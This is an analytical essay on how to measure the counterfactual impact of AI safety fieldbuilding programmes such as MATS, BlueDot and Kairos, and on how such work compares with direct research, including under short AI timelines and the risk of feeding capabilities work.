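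BlueDot has done better than this in the past. For BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, staff checked the application forms of the 342 people they had offered places and found that only 18 had been working on AI safety when they applied. Staff then searched for everyone online and sent out a survey in January 2024, and found 123 in roughly full-time safety work. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot judged that they would not be in AI safety without the course.

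At about £440 a student, the course cost around £150,000, or £1,200 for each of the 123 alumni in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20. Both are cheap, but the sixfold gap shows how much the cost per person depends on the counterfactual. The 20 could be an overestimate, because interest in AI rose sharply over those two years and some of them might have changed their plans anyway. It could also be an underestimate, because some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 of that year's 450 applicants who got no offer. That would have given it some idea of what people do without the course, though with so high an acceptance rate they were probably weaker candidates.

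MATS has more data on its alumni than most programmes and is more open about the data's weaknesses. The cohort figures in the table come from the 106 survey respondents whom MATS could match to its application records. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound. The categories are also hard to interpret, because 94% of the latest group of 18 people count as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Either the categories overlap or someone miscoded the answers. MATS's own summary gives a lower share at safety organisations, at 50 to 80% or more.

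In the same survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 cited professional connections and 21 cited a mentor's reference. These benefits do not all count equally in the calculation, because a fellow who has learned to do better research adds something to the field, whereas a fellow with a better CV may only have beaten an equally good candidate to the job. However, a trusted credential does save employers time sorting applications, and they could estimate how much.

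In an earlier survey, 78% of MATS alumni said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and an alum who answers "possibly" is claiming very little. MATS has since advertised for someone to produce better figures. The job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), sets counterfactual impact rather than raw counts as the standard.

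Kairos used an AI agent to search for everyone who had been through its programmes. Staff then checked each match by hand and counted only people at organisations they considered committed to AI safety. They found around 80, which Kairos calls a conservative total. This method avoids the bias of a voluntary survey, though it will miss people with little presence online. Kairos does not say how many people it searched for, so readers cannot calculate a placement rate.

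Kairos gives three reasons for claiming much of the credit. It works with people at an early stage, many of the 80 had been through no other organisation's programmes, and surveys before and after its programmes showed changes. The second reason addresses double counting well, but it doesn't show that these people would have stayed out of the field without Kairos, since a keen student who missed SPAR might have applied somewhere else. Kairos has already built the search, so it could run it again on the applicants SPAR turned down and get both rates for the formula with little extra work.

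### Two earlier attempts to estimate the difference

Holton and Yagudin's study of AI Safety Camp, published in January 2024, is still one of the few outside evaluations of a fieldbuilding programme. The camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb, whose two directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclose this and say that Holton investigated independently.

One evaluation tracked 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 had no relevant publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project itself, for an optimistic conversion rate of 20.8%. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left 8 who had plausibly changed direction, or 7.9%. A survey of all 249 past participants got only 24 replies, and four respondents called the camp pivotal. If nobody who ignored the survey felt the same,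 the rate would be 1.6%.

Holton and Yagudin were 70% confident in their final estimate, that 5 to 10% of participants became researchers because of the camp. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, with $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, but he found several clear cases. However, they had no comparison group and had to infer from each person's history whether the camp had mattered. They also couldn't judge how good the new researchers' work was. Their cost estimates are now several years old, and are most useful for showing that the answer can vary tenfold under reasonable assumptions.

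The Center for AI Safety tried to include quality in a set of models it commissioned in 2023. Their unit was the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). The models scale a year up or down for differences such as a more able researcher or a less relevant topic. They then subtract the research years expected without the programme from those expected with it.

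The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives a simple example in which a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for the 58 years between graduation and retirement. The example assumes that without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. The programme therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 per million dollars.

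More realistic assumptions changed the results greatly. The estimate for a student group at a top university started at 520 research years per million dollars, based only on the group's cost and size. Adding students' career prospects, ability and choice of topic raised it to 2,800. Allowing for productivity, people leaving AI research and the lower value of later work then cut it to 140. The adjustment for later work assumed that research loses 20% of its value for every year's delay, so a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because it needs more advanced models, a year of research today would be worth about a quarter of a year done eight years from now. The Center for AI Safety said there was no consensus on how the value of research changes over time.

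Some of the results are very hard to believe. A $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference was estimated to produce 150 research years, while paying an exceptionally productive scientist $500,000 for a year was estimated to produce 84. The Center for AI Safety did report results that reflected badly on it, including that its own discontinued summer course did worse than funding a PhD student. But most of the inputs were quick guesses by staff and practitioners. The Center's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes the models as a support for decisions, not a way of making them. Their lasting use is to show organisers which assumptions they disagree about.

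### Rejected applicants as a comparison group

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot Impact, ARENA and the Anthropic and Astra fellowships. None has published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two publish the response rate for the survey behind their claims, one publishes a full cost per outcome, and none defined success before a cohort began. The closest she found to such a comparison in effective altruism was a 2024 study that compared people who had attended EAGx conferences with people who hadn't, but it did not use the admissions process to choose the two groups.

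She recommends a regression discontinuity design. Organisers plot all applicants' later outcomes against their application scores. Stronger applicants will do better on both sides of the cutoff, so the line should slope upwards. If the programme works, the line will also jump at the cutoff by the size of the programme's effect, because the last person admitted and the first person rejected are nearly identical except that one of them took part.

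Researchers outside AI safety use this method to study research funding. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* compares young scientists who narrowly won a Dutch grant for working abroad with nearly equal applicants who narrowly missed it. It measures outcomes including whether they left academia, how much they published and how often they were cited. An AI safety fellowship also picks a limited number of people from a ranked list, so the method should transfer fairly well.

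It would not transfer perfectly to MATS. For the summer 2026 cohort, about 600 applicants for empirical research reached the final stage on a composite score, but mentors then chose the fellows using their own judgement. The sharp cutoff therefore decides only who can apply to mentors. Presumably few people just above it received offers, so any jump there would be small. The mentors' rankings would be a better starting point, with the people just below the last offer in each stream as the comparison group.

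MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* linked application records to a tracker with 584 entries on what its fellows have published. To measure its effect, MATS also needs the same information about the people it rejected. Some of them will have become fellows later, since MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Others will have gone to a different fellowship. Both make MATS's effect look smaller, because the comparison group then includes people who got training. Rejection could also discourage good people from trying again, which would make the effect look larger.

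Kidd mainly objected to a commenter's bolder suggestion that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. He replied that mentors volunteer their time and want only the strongest fellows, that there may be just a few years until AGI, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months. These are good reasons not to randomise a flagship programme's top applicants, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which would take nothing from mentors or fellows, as Thomas-Walters pointed out.

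Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, raised a harder problem. In a class of 15, the organisers expect the best three to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and they run the bootcamp mostly for those three. A near-miss study, which compares the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, won't show what the bootcamp did for the first. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the effect on them may be smaller than it seems. A near-miss study can't show which of them is right. It can help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, but not whether the whole programme is worthwhile. For the strongest participants, detailed histories like Hobbhahn's are probably the best evidence available, especially if somebody checks them with employers and co-founders.

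Unpublished evidence may be better than what is public. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS without releasing them. He also doubts that outside evaluators would know enough about AI safety to judge which research matters. That may be true of research quality, but counting who has a safety job takes much less expertise. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, which includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

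### A protocol for a small programme

A programme with about 30 places a round can do most of this with a spreadsheet and a few days' work.

| When | What the organisers do |
|---|---|
| Before applications open | Write down what counts as success, when they will check, who will be in the comparison group and what would make them stop. Post it publicly with a date. |
| Application | Ask everyone about their current work, career plans and other programmes they are applying to. Ask permission to follow them up whether or not they get in. |
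| Decision day | List the 30 strongest applicants they rejected. |
| 6 months later | Send both groups a short survey and look everybody up online. |
| 18 months later | Do the same again, then calculate the extra careers and the cost of each. |

Thomas-Walters suggests using full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision as the main outcome. The 18 months should start on the day of the decision for both participants and rejected applicants, or participants will get extra months to find a job. People who accept a place and then drop out should still be counted as participants, since removing them would make the programme look better than it was. Whoever decides which jobs count as AI safety work should not know who took part. Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey, so it may be worth paying them. One commenter on the audit suggested $50 each, or $1,500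 for a group of 30.

If there are more borderline applicants than places, organisers can admit the clear favourites and draw lots among the rest. Comparing the later careers of those who won and lost the draw is fairer than comparing people who were selected and rejected by score. The draw is also easier to defend to applicants than it sounds if organisers explain it beforehand, because assessors can't reliably rank people that close together. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers over time. The two who turned out strongest were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

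One round of 30 will be too small to show much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 40%, organisers need about 150 people in each group. One programme would take five rounds to reach that number, but five similar programmes could reach it in a single round if they used the same definitions and pooled their results. A programme that has kept its old scores can start with earlier rounds, once it has past applicants' consent or has properly documented its legal grounds for using their data.

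Organisers can start applying the stopping rule sooner, because the number of alumni in safety jobs is an upper limit on how many careers the programme changed. Suppose each round costs $300,000 and the organisers will pay at most $100,000 per extra career, so they need three per round. If only two of the 30 participants have safety jobs after 18 months, the programme has failed even if it caused both, and the organisers should stop or redesign it. If ten have safety jobs, they continue until they have data on 150 people in each group, then stop if the difference between the groups is below 10 percentage points.

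## Comparing fieldbuilding with direct work

Someone who could either run a good programme or do safety research has to judge which would achieve more. The usual reason for choosing the programme is the multiplier argument, the claim that helping several people into direct work achieves more than doing it oneself.

### The multiplier argument

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal starts with a simple version. You can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. If you succeed with the friend, you have almost doubled what you achieve in your lifetime. She calls this the naive case, because it holds only under certain conditions:

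- The fieldbuilder can reach people about as able as she is.
- Her effort changes what they do.
- The work they go on to do is valuable.
- Her own direct work would not have been worth more.

In a hypothetical example, a fieldbuilder gives up a year of research to work closely with 40 people. Two of them (5%) go into safety work because of her. Each stays for four years and is half as productive as she would have been as a researcher. Her year of fieldbuilding therefore produces the equivalent of 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 years of her own research. If she had changed only 1% of the careers, the average gain would have been 0.8 years, less than the year she gave up, so she should have stayed in research.

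The recruits' ability can matter more than their number. 80,000 Hours says talent is often heavy-tailed, meaning the top performers achieve considerably more than their peers. An outstanding researcher would therefore have to recruit many average ones to make up for the research she gave up. But an average researcher who organises well may recruit somebody much better than herself, so the case for fieldbuilding is stronger for her.

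Fieldbuilders often speed up a career that would have happened anyway. Julian Hazell told Bergal that a career grant and a policy fellowship were very important to him, but that he would probably have ended up in AI governance without them. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks knowing people at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously may have saved about six months. Six months of extra work is a real gain, but only an eighth of the four years in the example.

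It is harder to say whether the recruits' work is valuable. One commenter on Bergal's essay thinks most current alignment work is useless, like most work in any field. If that's right, the fieldbuilder's own research would probably have been useless too, so the criticism doesn't favor direct work. But she should care more about whom she recruits, and for what, than about how many. Another commenter asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. A full calculation would subtract the value of whatever recruits give up, and the result would be negative if their new work did harm.

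Direct work also brings people into the field. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB 1047, a California AI bill that set off a wide public debate and was probably many policymakers' first contact with AI safety. A researcher who publishes a striking result may recruit more people than someone who runs a reading group.

### Fourteen careers each?

80,000 Hours uses BlueDot Impact to show how large the multiplier could be. If BlueDot's courses made each of its nearly 1,000 alumni in AI safety jobs only about 10% more likely to join the field, they produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. BlueDot had seven staff at the time, so this is about 14 careers per staff member.

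The 10% is a guess, but a reasonable one, since BlueDot's study of its 2022 course implies 16% (20 out of 123). The figure of 1,000 is more doubtful because it probably includes jobs outside AI safety.

The staff also had help from facilitators who led the discussions, funders who paid for the courses, and presumably fellowships that some alumni completed before anyone hired them. The table shows how the result changes as we divide the credit among them and then relax two other assumptions. The fractions are invented, and each row includes the adjustments above it.

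| Assumption | Careers | Careers per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' estimate | 100 | 14 |
| Half the credit goes to facilitators and funders | 50 | 7 |
| Half of the rest goes to later programmes | 25 | 3.6 |
| Only half of the 1,000 jobs are in AI safety | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| Recruits achieve half as much as the staff would have | 6.25 | 0.9 |

Four fairly ordinary adjustments reduce the estimate from 14 careers to less than one. Even less than one could still be a good return, because nobody has yet spent a whole career working at BlueDot.

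Splitting credit for a career among the programmes that contributed to it stops donors from counting that career twice, but it is less useful to someone choosing a job. If a person would not have worked in AI safety without her programme, she can count that person's whole career, even if it also depended on another programme.

A job-seeker should instead subtract what the next-best candidate would have achieved in the same post. If that person would have done 80% as well, taking a job that produces 14 careers adds about three. If the post would have stayed empty, it adds all 14. The same reasoning applies to research jobs, so the comparison depends heavily on which kind of job employers find harder to fill.

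### Are fieldbuilders scarce?

Kairos and Constellation estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will do AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only about 300 will do fellowships for other kinds of work. A field might need seven or eight researchers for every generalist, so hiring is better evidence of a shortage than these numbers are. The two organisations say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are committed to the mission, know the field and are generally competent.

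The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a three-month policy fellowship. 80,000 Hours reports that one round drew thousands of applications, while IAPS heard from only a few qualified people for a job helping to run the fellowship. Leaders across the field also told 80,000 Hours that many people in direct work should switch to fieldbuilding.

Most of these sources have an interest in the answer. Kairos and Constellation published their figures while announcing the Generator Residency, which trains generalists, and 80,000 Hours is a fieldbuilding organisation. But an employer gains little by inventing a vacancy it cannot fill, so the organisations that report hiring difficulties probably do have them.

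Other employers have less trouble. In 2026, a team of people trying to move into generalist jobs approached about 20 organisations and reported on seven interviews, two with the same person, and one written response. A small, established research organisation told them that hiring generalists was not one of its main problems, because it had filled its last difficult operations post through a referral. But someone who matches candidates to jobs said that about half the roles they dealt with each year were close to operations. The team concluded that the gap affects organisations very unevenly.

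Several interviewees thought the real shortage was of senior people. Plenty of motivated junior generalists wanted to enter the field, but few candidates had spent years managing staff, running operations or dealing with government. The sample is tiny and leans towards fieldbuilding and governance organisations. However, the interviewers had expected to find a general shortage, so the evidence against one deserves some weight.

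Research employers describe a similar problem. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found many talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them, which forced organisations to hire people who needed little supervision. He also found growing demand for "amplifiers", who manage projects and help researchers get more done. Experience may therefore be scarcer than any particular type of worker, and a reported shortage of fieldbuilders does not necessarily mean that a new graduate would be hard to replace.

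The shortage may also be easing. Kairos said around September 2026 that many more people had begun moving from research into generalist work since it warned of the shortage in April.

### How hundreds can apply and nobody get the job

Suppose 400 people apply for a job running a fellowship. A fifth care enough about the mission, a tenth know the field well, and a quarter have the necessary general competence. If these qualities are independent, two applicants have all three (400 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2). If one takes another job and the other fails the work test, the position stays unfilled.

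In practice the qualities are correlated. People who care about AI safety are more likely to have read about it, which raises the number. But they tend to be young, and most experienced managers have never worked in the field, which lowers the number for senior posts.

If the employer were willing to teach whoever it hired about the field, there would be 20 suitable applicants instead of two. Several people in the interview study thought this was realistic, because a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

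Someone who had run a small national AI safety group thought that learning the field quickly would take far more individual mentoring than newcomers get, and that people who reduce its competing worldviews to a few bullet points are fooling themselves. How much a fieldbuilder needs to understand probably depends on the job. Someone who chooses fellows or research agendas needs to understand those disagreements, but someone who negotiates with venues does not.

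Employers may also miss good people. In the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety: what happens next*, someone with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. This person replied that public health staff often tackle new problems with too little information and money. The interview study suggested that employers mistake a candidate's unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment. AI-written applications make strangers even harder to judge, so employers turn to people they already know.

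A prospective fieldbuilder can infer little about her own chances or value from a large number of applications. The employer may have no good alternative to her if she already meets all the requirements, but her application won't relieve the shortage of qualified candidates if she lacks one that the employer won't teach.

### How much time is left

The multiplier argument was easier to make when a recruit could expect to do forty years of useful work. If AI will soon do most of what top human experts do, recruits who need long training may arrive too late. If that point is *T* years away and a recruit takes *d* years to become useful, they can contribute for (*T* − *d*) / *T* of the remaining time.

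That share applies to someone recruited today. If a fieldbuilder keeps recruiting, each new person has less time left than the last. Suppose she adds *r* people a year, each as productive as she would have been. Recruiting is worthwhile only for the first *T* − *d* years, so she recruits *r*(*T* − *d*) people, who each work for an average of (*T* − *d*) / 2 useful years. Together they do *r*(*T* − *d*)² / 2 years of work, while she gives up *T* years of her own. She breaks even when *r* = 2*T* / (*T* − *d*)².

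| Years left | Share left after a 7-month delay | Share left after a 2-year delay | Recruits a year to break even, 7-month delay | Recruits a year to break even, 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0% | 11.5 | Impossible |
| 2 | 71% | 0% | 2.0 | Impossible |
| 3 | 81% | 33% | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 88% | 60% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 94% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If seven people had worked at BlueDot for five years, 80,000 Hours' figure of 100 careers would mean each person changed about three careers a year. With a seven-month delay, that rate is enough for fieldbuilding to match direct work if two years are left, but not if only one is. The most pessimistic row of the BlueDot table gives less than 0.2 careers a year, which is not quite enough even with ten years left. Uncertainty about how many careers a programme changes therefore matters as much as uncertainty about timelines.

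Seven months is the midpoint of Kairos's current range of 5 to 9 months for its most promising participants, and two years is the midpoint of its earlier range. Kairos thinks people now move faster mainly because the problem feels more urgent, and it has seen some people drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. But the new estimate covers perhaps the top 10% of people in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, so someone who recruits more typical students should probably assume a longer delay.

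The most alarming recent forecast leaves little time even for recruits who become useful quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The end of 2027 is about 13 months away, so a recruit who took seven months to become useful would be useful for 46% of that time, and one who took nine months for 31%.

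These dates have moved a lot in a short time and could move again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group.

The group's biggest reason for the November change was a METR report that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary. The article also says that most people in the field still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

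Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if things take longer. He made the same point in *AI #194*, telling readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with life mostly normal.

Someone who takes this advice should average over several possible timelines. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that one year is left, a 30% chance of three years and a 20% chance of ten. A recruit who takes seven months to train would do 2.8 useful years of work on average, and one who takes two years would still do 1.9. Most of that work happens if timelines are long, so slow training still has value even when short timelines are likely. But she might reasonably give extra weight to work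 done under short timelines if she thinks the danger is greater then.

The formula also gives no value to work done after the deadline. This underestimates later work if people still have to decide how to govern powerful AI, or if governments and companies slow its development. Direct work can involve a delay too, so if a reader new to research would need a year's training first, the comparison should subtract that year from the time available for direct work.

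Short timelines matter less for some kinds of fieldbuilding than for others. A research manager or a grantmaker can almost immediately help people who are already doing useful work. A workshop for experienced professionals may take months to have an effect, and a programme for schoolchildren usually takes years. However, one commenter on Bergal's essay says that some high-school students become useful in less than a year.

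### Which work will AI take over first?

One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. By the time they can do what today's systems can, newer systems will be further ahead. If so, a fieldbuilder who spends 2027 training junior researchers may be preparing them for jobs that will no longer exist. The commenter would already put less effort into the early stages of the talent funnel.

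Others disagreed. One replied that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that more comes from helping others understand AI and what is at stake. This person also thought able newcomers would use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they wouldn't need five years' experience to be useful. The first commenter accepted that the worry applied much less to policy and communications, but still expected AI to take over the jobs of people who knew too little about safety to direct AI well.

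Employers who spoke to MATS Research expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. They said senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they could spot bad code, while junior engineers often accepted it. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and people skills to become more valuable.

80,000 Hours thinks fieldbuilders develop social and entrepreneurial skills that are hard to automate. People may trust a mentor they have met more than a chatbot, and somebody has to decide whom to bring together and why. Kairos and Constellation also think safety research could be automated sooner than most other work. Mowshowitz reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, which is some evidence against that prediction. AI can also do a good deal of fieldbuilding, as Kairos's automated screening and alumni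 search show.

Even if fieldbuilders keep their jobs for longer, the advantage could be brief. Lifland and colleagues think it quite possible that AI will master research and nearly everything else by the end of 2027. Fieldbuilding is also useful only if the people it trains can still do useful work. If AI takes over research while people still run the fellowships, fieldbuilders will still have jobs, but they will be training people for work that AI does better. It would then be more useful to train people to manage projects, advise governments or check what AI systems produce.

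### How to divide the talent

Bergal thinks too few people do fieldbuilding. She argues that many of the marginal hires at larger organisations such as Apollo Research, METR, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding a fieldbuilding organisation or joining one early. A marginal hire is someone the organisation would not have taken on if it had had slightly fewer places, so she is not telling the best researchers at these organisations to leave.

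She says this is an intuition, based partly on her own experience, and that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical safety and grants for fieldbuilding, and came to think the fieldbuilding team was having several times more impact, perhaps ten times. She believes the gap has since narrowed because there are now better technical projects to fund.

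Bergal asked several people outside fieldbuilding for their opinions. Hazell said he would move a decent number of people out of research and policy if he could. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, said many projects need a founder or a couple of excellent hires. Both worked for the same funder as Bergal, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was more cautious than Bergal. He thought marginal hires who could found or lead such an organisation should strongly consider it, but he did not know how many could. If 5 out of 50 could, the field should try to find those five, and the other 45 would probably do more good where they are. Being good enough for a junior research post is poor evidence of being able to recruit a team and raise money.

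Shlegeris also compared Redwood with MATS as ways of getting more safety research done. He thought it very unclear which was better, but said MATS was at the very least competitive. He added that anyone who had used a rule of thumb to rule out working on MATS in its early days had been badly wrong. However, MATS is unusually successful, so this comparison is not enough to show how the average new fellowship compares with Redwood.

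Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field does too little fieldbuilding, but he put more emphasis on people in direct work doing some alongside their research, because he thinks the two go well together. This takes less time away from research than changing jobs. A researcher who mentors someone for four hours a week over three months gives up about 52 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. If her mentoring adds two percentage points to the chance that an equally able person will do three years of safety research, it produces about three extra weeks of research on average.

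Greenblatt's approach also draws on current research experience, which full-time organisers often lack. Adam Kaufman thinks his conversation with Shlegeris at a student retreat probably got him his job at Redwood. Shlegeris only had to turn up and talk, but students had spent weeks organising the event. A researcher who can spare a weekend should probably do what Shlegeris did, and leave the organising to people who are better at it.

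## Ways fieldbuilding can do harm

A fieldbuilder who changes forty people's careers contributes to whatever those people go on to do, including any harm. Bergal accepts this, and says fieldbuilders can misrepresent important ideas to large audiences, put off potential sympathizers, or give influence to people who make the field worse. Her best guess is that the good has far outweighed the harm, even counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor convicted of fraud, though her critics are less sure.

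### Feeding the AI companies

Much of what a safety researcher learns is also useful for making AI more powerful, so some people who train for safety work end up in capabilities work. A commenter on Bergal's essay used invented numbers to argue that this may not matter much. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme trains 1,000 more people, half of whom go into each kind of work. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. It would rise only if the programme sent more than ten people into capabilities work for each one it sent into safety.

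However, the programme has also sped up AI progress. Suppose 10,000 capabilities researchers would take five years to build dangerously powerful AI, and that the time needed is inversely proportional to their number. The extra 500 researchers would bring the date forward by about three months.

Safety research can speed up AI. When Kairos (2026) announced its $50 million grant, one commenter asked readers to imagine that the current speed of AI progress requires one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers. Training equal numbers of each could then speed AI up. The last column of the table assumes that each safety researcher adds half as much to AI progress as a capabilities researcher.

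| | Before the programme | After it | After it, if safety work also speeds up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers per safety researcher | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Years until dangerous AI | 5 | 4.76 | 4.67 |
| Researcher-years of safety work done by then | 5,000 | 7,140 | 7,000 |

In both cases, safety researchers get at least 40% more work done before the deadline, but governments lose three or four months. That is a good trade if the main problem is a shortage of safety research, but a bad one if governments mainly need more time to act.

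Kidd largely agrees that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. In a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that all safety work is capabilities work. He and the host discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed the method to make models do what people wanted, which also made the models useful enough to sell. Kidd was undecided about whether this had sped up AI unnecessarily, but he thought somebody else would soon have done it.

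### How many alumni do capabilities work?

Kidd says that MATS has eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job. The programme's published survey gives a much higher ratio. Of the 72 alumni of the first four cohorts who responded in 2024, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. That is 56 to 1, or 35 to 1 without the independent researchers. Two more alumni working on capabilities replied too late for MATS to include them. Adding them would raise the capabilities share to 4.1%, though MATS considers this misleading because other alumni also replied late.

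The two ratios can be reconciled, because only 46% of alumni answered the survey, leaving about 85 who did not. If 48 of those were in safety work and 12 in capabilities work, the overall ratio would be exactly 8 to 1. People who have gone into capabilities work have an obvious reason to ignore a safety programme's survey. Kidd says his figure comes from data that follow alumni over time, so it probably includes later cohorts and people who have since changed jobs, which makes it the better guide. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026, so at 8 to 1, up to about 50 could be in capabilities work.

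Other fellowships may do a little better. Someone who looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, estimated that about 30 of them (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. They did the count quickly and asked readers to treat the results as rough.

Kidd thinks a programme would break even if it produced about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though he says 10 would not be a crazy estimate. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, MATS had earlier valued one more fellow in safety at 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, partly because most of those researchers worked on things like image generation. A MATS fellow who switches to capabilities probably counts for more than a typical researcher, having spent months studying language models with expert help. But even if that fellow counts as ten, the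 eight who work in safety would be worth 40 to 80 by MATS's own estimate, so the programme would still come out well ahead as long as their jobs do some good.

### Do safety jobs at AI companies count?

MATS generally counts a job on an AI company's safety team as safety work. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka argued that such jobs may do more harm than good. He thinks working at the companies has pressured many researchers into drastically understating the risks, and he doubts that their applied safety work has achieved much. As evidence, he said that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as likely to be safe when scaled up to superintelligence as whatever Anthropic was building. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work had some value, and that he would like more people doing such work both there and on Kimi.

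There is some evidence that companies influence what their researchers say. A former OpenAI employee, who was not named because they feared retaliation, told the AI news site Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that this affected which projects people would take on (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). But company staff do sometimes speak up. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

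The value of safety work at AI companies could change this calculation considerably. Suppose three of every eight MATS alumni in safety jobs work at AI companies. If their work is worthless, the ratio of helpful to harmful jobs falls from 8:1 to 5:1. If it does as much harm as capabilities work, the ratio falls to 5:4. Programmes should report safety jobs at AI companies separately so that readers can calculate the ratio using their own assumptions.

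Organisers can also discourage people who mainly want a job in AI. MATS tried to do this by paying less than an industry internship, requiring applicants to engage with difficult questions about AI safety, and advertising mostly where people already cared about the subject. Its stipend for summer 2027 is about $1,600 a week, less than half what Anthropic pays its fellows. But low pay also deters committed people with children or debts. MATS now advertises more widely, including by sponsoring the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

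Advisers can tell people when a company job isn't necessary. Kidd thinks researchers can do excellent interpretability work on openly available models, but that research on how weaker models can supervise stronger ones benefits more from access to the newest systems. Some people will take company jobs and later regret it. The commenter who questioned Kairos wanted a serious programme to encourage people to leave those jobs if they come to think they are making things worse. Fieldbuilders could start cheaply by calling alumni at AI companies once a year and offering a few months' money to anyone who wants to look for another job.

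### Did the field create the companies it worries about?

Another commenter on Bergal's essay argued that, loosely speaking, early efforts to spread concern about AI risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If fieldbuilding is blamed for those companies, the commenter wrote, its total effect so far has probably been strongly negative, but it isn't clear that fieldbuilding should be blamed.

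The connection is plausible. When Kidd complained that the field undervalued founders, Habryka asked whether the central examples weren't the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as a key figure in effective altruism's early days, although he now distances himself from it.

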